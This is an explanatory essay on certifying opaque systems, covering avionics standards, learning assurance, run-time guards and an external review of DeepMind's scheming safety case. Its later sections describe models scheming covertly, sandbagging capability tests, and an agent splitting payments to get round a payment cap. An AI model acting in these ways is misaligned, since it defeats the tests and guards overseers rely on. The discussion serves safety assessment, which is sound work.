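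The account faces a regress, since each method of checking reliability must itself be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the regress ends. Everyone who relies on evidence has some version of this problem, so it is hardly an objection to opaque systems in particular.

Extending the account from simulations to evolved or trained systems raises a more serious difficulty. To verify a simulation, scientists compare the program with equations they wrote beforehand, often from a well-tested theory. No such equations exist for the tone circuit or a chatbot. Agreement between copies can also mislead, as it did with the fifty image recognisers that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but diverged on pixelated ones. Trust in these systems therefore has to rest mainly on validation and the track record.

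A track record must also belong to the right process. When the glass detector gives an answer, the process could be "this chip on a laboratory bench", "this chip in a hot attic" or "a chip from this search procedure", and each may have a different reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Reliabilism gives the buyer a good reason to accept test results as grounds for belief, but she still has to show that the tests sampled the process she will use.

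Sekanina placed evolved systems, which he thought people generally could not understand, between ordinary computers and brains. Engineers specify an evolved device in advance and can build it, as with a computer, but no abstract model of its workings exists beforehand, as with a brain. He argued that an evolved device is a computing mechanism if correct outputs are enough to make it one, but not if its physical states must also correspond to the states of an abstract model. He thought such devices were useful in practice and that the lack of understanding was only "sometimes problematic".

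### When the precedents apply

A hospital can treat a neural network that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs much as it would treat a drug. It can keep the weights fixed and test the network on photographs that the makers have never seen, taken with the hospital's own cameras. It must also count any earlier versions that failed.

If the test photographs come from routine appointments, nothing in them distinguishes the test from ordinary use. The hospital can then compare patients' health with and without the network, restrict it to the task it passed, and have doctors recheck a random sample of its results for as long as it is in service. This evidence is good even if nobody can explain how the network works. The inputs are narrow, a trial can measure the required failure rate, and a doctor can often correct a mistake at a later appointment.

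A firm can test a chatbot in a similar way by sending a random half of its customers' requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. This would reveal a moderate change in the rate of bad answers but, like a drug trial, would probably miss rare harms.

The precedents give much less support for relying on an agent that has access to a company's files and bank accounts. Its developers may have trained it on tasks like those in the test, it may recognise an artificial task, and each update in effect creates a new system that earlier tests did not cover. Monitoring cannot undo a large payment to the wrong account. To rely on such an agent, its owner would need a known limit on what it can do, as the antenna's engineers had. She can set one without understanding the model, for example with a simple program outside the agent's control that blocks any payment above a set amount.

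## Whether such systems can be certified

Aviation regulators approve software that hundreds of lives depend on. A black-box test of a one-in-a-billion failure rate would take 342,000 years, so they rely mainly on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the software. This evidence is persuasive partly because other people can read the finished program and understand why each piece is there, which nobody can do with an evolved circuit or a trained network.

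### How regulators approve ordinary avionics

DO-178 is the core document for assuring the safety of airborne software, and DO-254 gives guidance for airborne electronic hardware, according to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service. The current version of DO-178 is DO-178C. Engineers assign each aircraft function a development assurance level based on what would happen if it failed, from level A for failures that could be catastrophic to level E for those with no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D.

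Many of the objectives concern a chain that runs from requirements to code. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when cabin pressure falls too low. Engineers divide this into smaller requirements, such as reading the pressure sensor ten times a second and comparing the reading with a limit. Programmers then write code for each small requirement, and testers write tests for it. Reviewers trace the chain in both directions to check that no requirement was forgotten and that every piece of code serves one. Engineers also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

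While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This is structural coverage, and the amount required depends on the level. Suppose the program sounds the warning if

airborne and (pressure low or sensor failed).

At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests here. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

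| Airborne | Pressure low | Sensor failed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | on |
| no | yes | no | off |
| yes | no | no | off |
| yes | no | yes | on |

The first two rows differ only in the first condition, the first and third rows differ only in the second, and the last two rows differ only in the third.

Four tests provide little evidence of reliability. They are useful because testers derive them from the requirements, so a line of code that no test has exercised needs an explanation. Either somebody forgot a test, somebody forgot a requirement, or the program contains code that nobody asked for. Measuring coverage is therefore a way to check whether the engineers can account for the whole program.

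None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C states that meeting a level does not imply one. The team shows that it did the work required for level A, and the regulator accepts that work as sufficient. Software approved this way has caused few accidents in decades of service, which supports the practice, but that record covers only programs that people wrote and other people reviewed.

DO-254 applies similar reasoning to chips, including FPGAs like the one Thompson used. His tone circuit could not have satisfied it, because nobody could trace any particular cell to a requirement.

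### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assessed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasted conventional software with trained models. Engineers of conventional software start from written requirements, produce a design that others can audit, and write source code that traces back to the requirements. With a trained model, data replace much of the written requirements, people cannot directly understand the design, and its details do not trace to anything the aircraft needs.

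Suppose a network has to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Engineers can require it to locate the runway to within a metre, but they cannot specify what a runway looks like in pixels. The labelled training pictures define that instead. If somebody has labelled a taxiway as a runway, that is in effect a mistake in the requirements, but reviewers of the written requirements will not find it.

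Traceability also fails at the code. A reviewer can easily trace the program that runs a network, since it consists mostly of multiplications and additions. But what the network does depends on its weights, and nobody can identify the requirement that a given weight serves.

Structural coverage tells us little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A network with a hidden response to some rare pattern would therefore reach 100 per cent with one picture of a runway, even though coverage should help to expose such unrequested functions.

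Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, also note that engineers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a small one in the aircraft. Differences between these computers can change how the network behaves unless engineers rigorously control those differences.

Unrepeatable results are a smaller obstacle here than for chatbots. The Air Current's glossary points out that a frozen network on suitable hardware may always give the same output for the same input. If it does, engineers can replay a failure exactly, but they still can't trace it to a mistaken requirement or a faulty line of code.

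### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance as the replacement. Under this approach, developers carry out planned work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements, and that it will perform well enough on new inputs. The agency's guidance adds a second set of steps, for data and training, to the usual sequence from requirements to tests.

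Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work. For the runway finder, these might be distances between 300 metres and 5 kilometres, daylight, paved runways and no more than moderate rain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper on EASA's approach, explains that this definition also guides which data developers select, collect and prepare. If the domain includes rain, the data must include pictures taken in rain. Developers must also show that the pictures cover the domain without serious gaps and are correctly labelled.

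Developers divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one, use another to compare versions, and keep the last for testing the version they choose. They also record how each version was made, from the raw pictures to the final weights. This traceability lets an investigator link a faulty network to a bad batch of pictures, but it does not explain what the weights do.

EASA also asks for quantified limits on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. A standard result in statistics shows why the separate test set matters. If the network gets a share e of N test pictures wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

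e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, the developers need about 15,000 pictures. If they measure the error on the training pictures instead, they must allow for the fact that training picked this network because it did well on them. The simplest way is to count every network that training could have produced. If there are H of them, the limit becomes

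e + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings, so the same margin requires about 110 million pictures. With a million weights, it requires about 110 billion. Theorists have found tighter limits, but the comparison shows how much the developers gain by keeping 15,000 pictures out of training.

Both formulas assume that the pictures match the operational profile. If nobody thought of low sun reflecting off a wet runway, the domain and the data may both omit it. Learning assurance makes developers write down their assumptions about the conditions, which lets a regulator question them, but somebody still has to think of the condition that matters.

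EASA also requires enough explainability for developers to debug the model and for pilots to interpret its outputs. Where developers can't fully understand the model's logic, the agency expects additional safety measures.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is concerned that the planned international standard emphasises the development process more than the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself and show that it meets them. The requirements cover how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its domain, its expected error and the statistical confidence in that estimate, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

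The FAA's worry seems well founded. Reviewers can check whether a careful software-writing process worked by reading the resulting program. They can't read a trained model's weights, and even a careful training process may produce models that perform differently from one another in bad conditions, as the fifty image recognisers did. But measurements on the finished model can't establish very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli showed, so a regulator who relied on them alone could approve only functions for which fairly frequent failures are acceptable.

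### What aviation regulators will approve

One neural network has already gone through much of the certification process. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document.

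The company had deliberately chosen an easy case. The function is at level D, the pilot can ignore its advice, and developers can compare the network's answers with those of the older algorithm. At level D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or traceability of source code, which are two of the links that a network breaks. The precedent shows that a regulator can accept a network where a mistake has minor consequences, but it offers no substitute for the missing links at level A.

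EASA has set a similar limit. It will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the network is trained before it goes into service by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers. It also gives no credit merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The joint committee's standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, has the same limits. Its first issue will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft to the FAA in August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In April 2026 a panel at EUROCAE (2026) still described the standard as forthcoming. The committee missed its June date, and in late October its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft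 due on 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

In its slides on the draft, the committee states that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A runway finder that is wrong on one picture in 10,000 can therefore count as correct only if somebody has decided that this error rate is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to judge a network, but it moves aviation from showing that engineers have accounted for a program's behaviour towards measuring how often the program fails.

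EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency extended its non-binding guidance paper to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. That same month an FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concluded that significant advances in assurance and certification were needed before such systems could take on safety-critical work.

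### Certifying a guard in place of the opaque part

The FAA-sponsored report also assessed run-time assurance, which avoids some of these difficulties. Engineers add a simple monitor alongside the opaque component. The opaque component has control while the aircraft is in a safe condition. If the monitor calculates that the aircraft is about to leave that condition, it switches control to a simple fallback that engineers have verified by ordinary means. The regulator then needs proof that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work, but much less evidence about the opaque component.

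The United States Air Force has fitted a guard of this kind to F-16 fighters since 2014. F-16 pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. The pilot is the opaque component here, but the guard does not depend on how the pilot's brain works, so the same design could back up a neural network.

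The guard has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If an aircraft is descending at speed v, the system takes t seconds to react and roll level, and the pull-up then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a, the height it loses is about

v × t + v² / 2a.

At 100 metres a second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, an aircraft needs 150 + 125, or 275 metres, to avoid a danger. A monitor that detected the danger at 200 metres would be correct but too late. One that intervened at 1,000 metres would be safe, but it would interrupt a great deal of normal flying, and pilots might switch it off.

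The system works because it can calculate the danger. Mountains don't move, and the aircraft measures its own position and speed. The system does not protect against other aircraft, which are not on the map.

Because of this limit, a guard can make only some uses of a language model safe. A program can enforce a cap on each payment because it can read the amount before the money moves. It cannot screen medical advice as simply, because the advice has no such number to check. A developer might use a second language model as the guard, but that model would also be opaque and would need its own evidence that it works. A guard can also create a loophole. If developers train an agent under a payment cap and reward it for completed purchases, the agent may learn to split one large payment into several small ones.

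EASA refuses to give credit merely because a network sits inside a larger system, so an applicant who uses a guard would presumably have to show which failures the guard catches and how soon.

### The safety case for a model that might scheme

No equivalent of DO-178C exists for the most capable language models. Some developers and government institutes have turned to safety cases instead. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues objectives its developer did not intend.

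DeepMind avoided the harder task of showing that the model had no such objectives. It argued instead that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic grasp of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

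The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first with published work and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on proxy tasks for the real abilities.

Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's argument, working about one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind for structuring the argument clearly and publishing the tests, but disputed both premises.

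They replied to the first premise that large harm doesn't require great stealth. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls, without anyone hiding anything.

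The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's premise concerns deliberate sabotage under supervision. But if a harmful change can get past supervision when nobody is trying to hide it, a saboteur might only need to make a change that looks ordinary.

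On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They gave no numbers, because any numbers would have been largely guesswork, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a model without the ability always fails the tests, and a model with it fails them anyway with probability q. If people thought beforehand that the model was as likely to have the ability as not, the chance that it lacks the ability after failing is

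1 / (1 + q).

This is 95 per cent if q is 0.05 and 67 per cent if q is 0.5. Five independent tests, each with a q of 0.5, would raise it to 97 per cent, because the model would have to fail all five by chance. But if the tests share a weakness, so that a model which fails one anyway will also fail the rest, the figure stays at 67 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues had several reasons to think q was not small. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the tests of stealth were not fully independent of one another. It was also unclear what system the tests had covered, because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated memory that the tested one lacked. The reviewers concluded, from experience in safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests of a black-box model are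 not enough on their own to support a decision with such high stakes.

They also found problems with the scope of the claim. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or Google's roughly 185,000 employees and the software behind Search and Android. The case also had no clear expiry date. It relies on models lacking certain abilities, but developers are trying to add several of them because a model that understands its circumstances better is usually a more useful product.

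The reviewers also objected to DeepMind's comparison of human oversight to the supervision of employees, because an AI system can produce work faster than people can read it, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. Finally, they objected that the case relied on tests of the product and included no evidence about the developer's processes and organisation.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, a technique for countering the optimism of people who write their own safety cases. DeepMind had clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the paper's main text records no rebuttal. Barrett and colleagues attributed the gaps to the state of the field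 more than to DeepMind. Finding the gaps took about four months of one person's work, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Legal duties to test

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer does much of the checking. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The article does not itself require an outside evaluator. For most uses that Annex III of the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, that assessor must be independent of the provider.

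The first official standard under the Act concerns the provider more than the product. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the European Commission had published the reference to EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. The provider must still meet the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, and a company with good quality management can still build a poor model. Aircraft fall under aviation law instead, and EASA is writing its rules partly to bring the Act's requirements into that law.

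### What an approval covers

These regimes all aim at assurance, but they assess different things.

| Regime | What assessors judge | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | One version of a program, largely through its development process | Traced requirements, reviews, tests, coverage | How often the program fails |
| Learning assurance | The process that produced a frozen model for stated conditions | Control of data, separate test sets, robustness tests | Conditions nobody included |
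| The FAA's requirements for the model | The deployed model | Measured error, confidence, sensitivity | Failures too rare to measure |
| Run-time guard | A use within limits that the guard enforces | Verified monitor and fallback | Dangers the monitor cannot recognise in time |
| DeepMind's safety case | A claim about one model in one kind of deployment | An argument supported by behavioural tests | Abilities the tests did not reveal |
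| Article 17 of the AI Act | An organisation | Its quality management system | How any particular model behaves |

A model's approval may no longer be valid after retraining, but an organisation's approval can remain valid when it releases a new model. This makes organisational approval attractive for products that change every few weeks. For the same reason, it is the weakest evidence about the version a customer is using today.

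The FAA objected to relying on the development process without enough evidence about the finished system, and DeepMind's reviewers objected to relying on the finished system without evidence about how it was developed. The objections are compatible, since each kind of evidence can reveal problems the other misses. Records of the training data can show that nobody collected pictures in rain, which a test set with the same gap would miss. Tests on the finished model can show that a process that looked sound on paper produced a bad result. No aviation regulator has yet accepted, on either kind of evidence, a neural network whose failure alone could bring down an aircraft.
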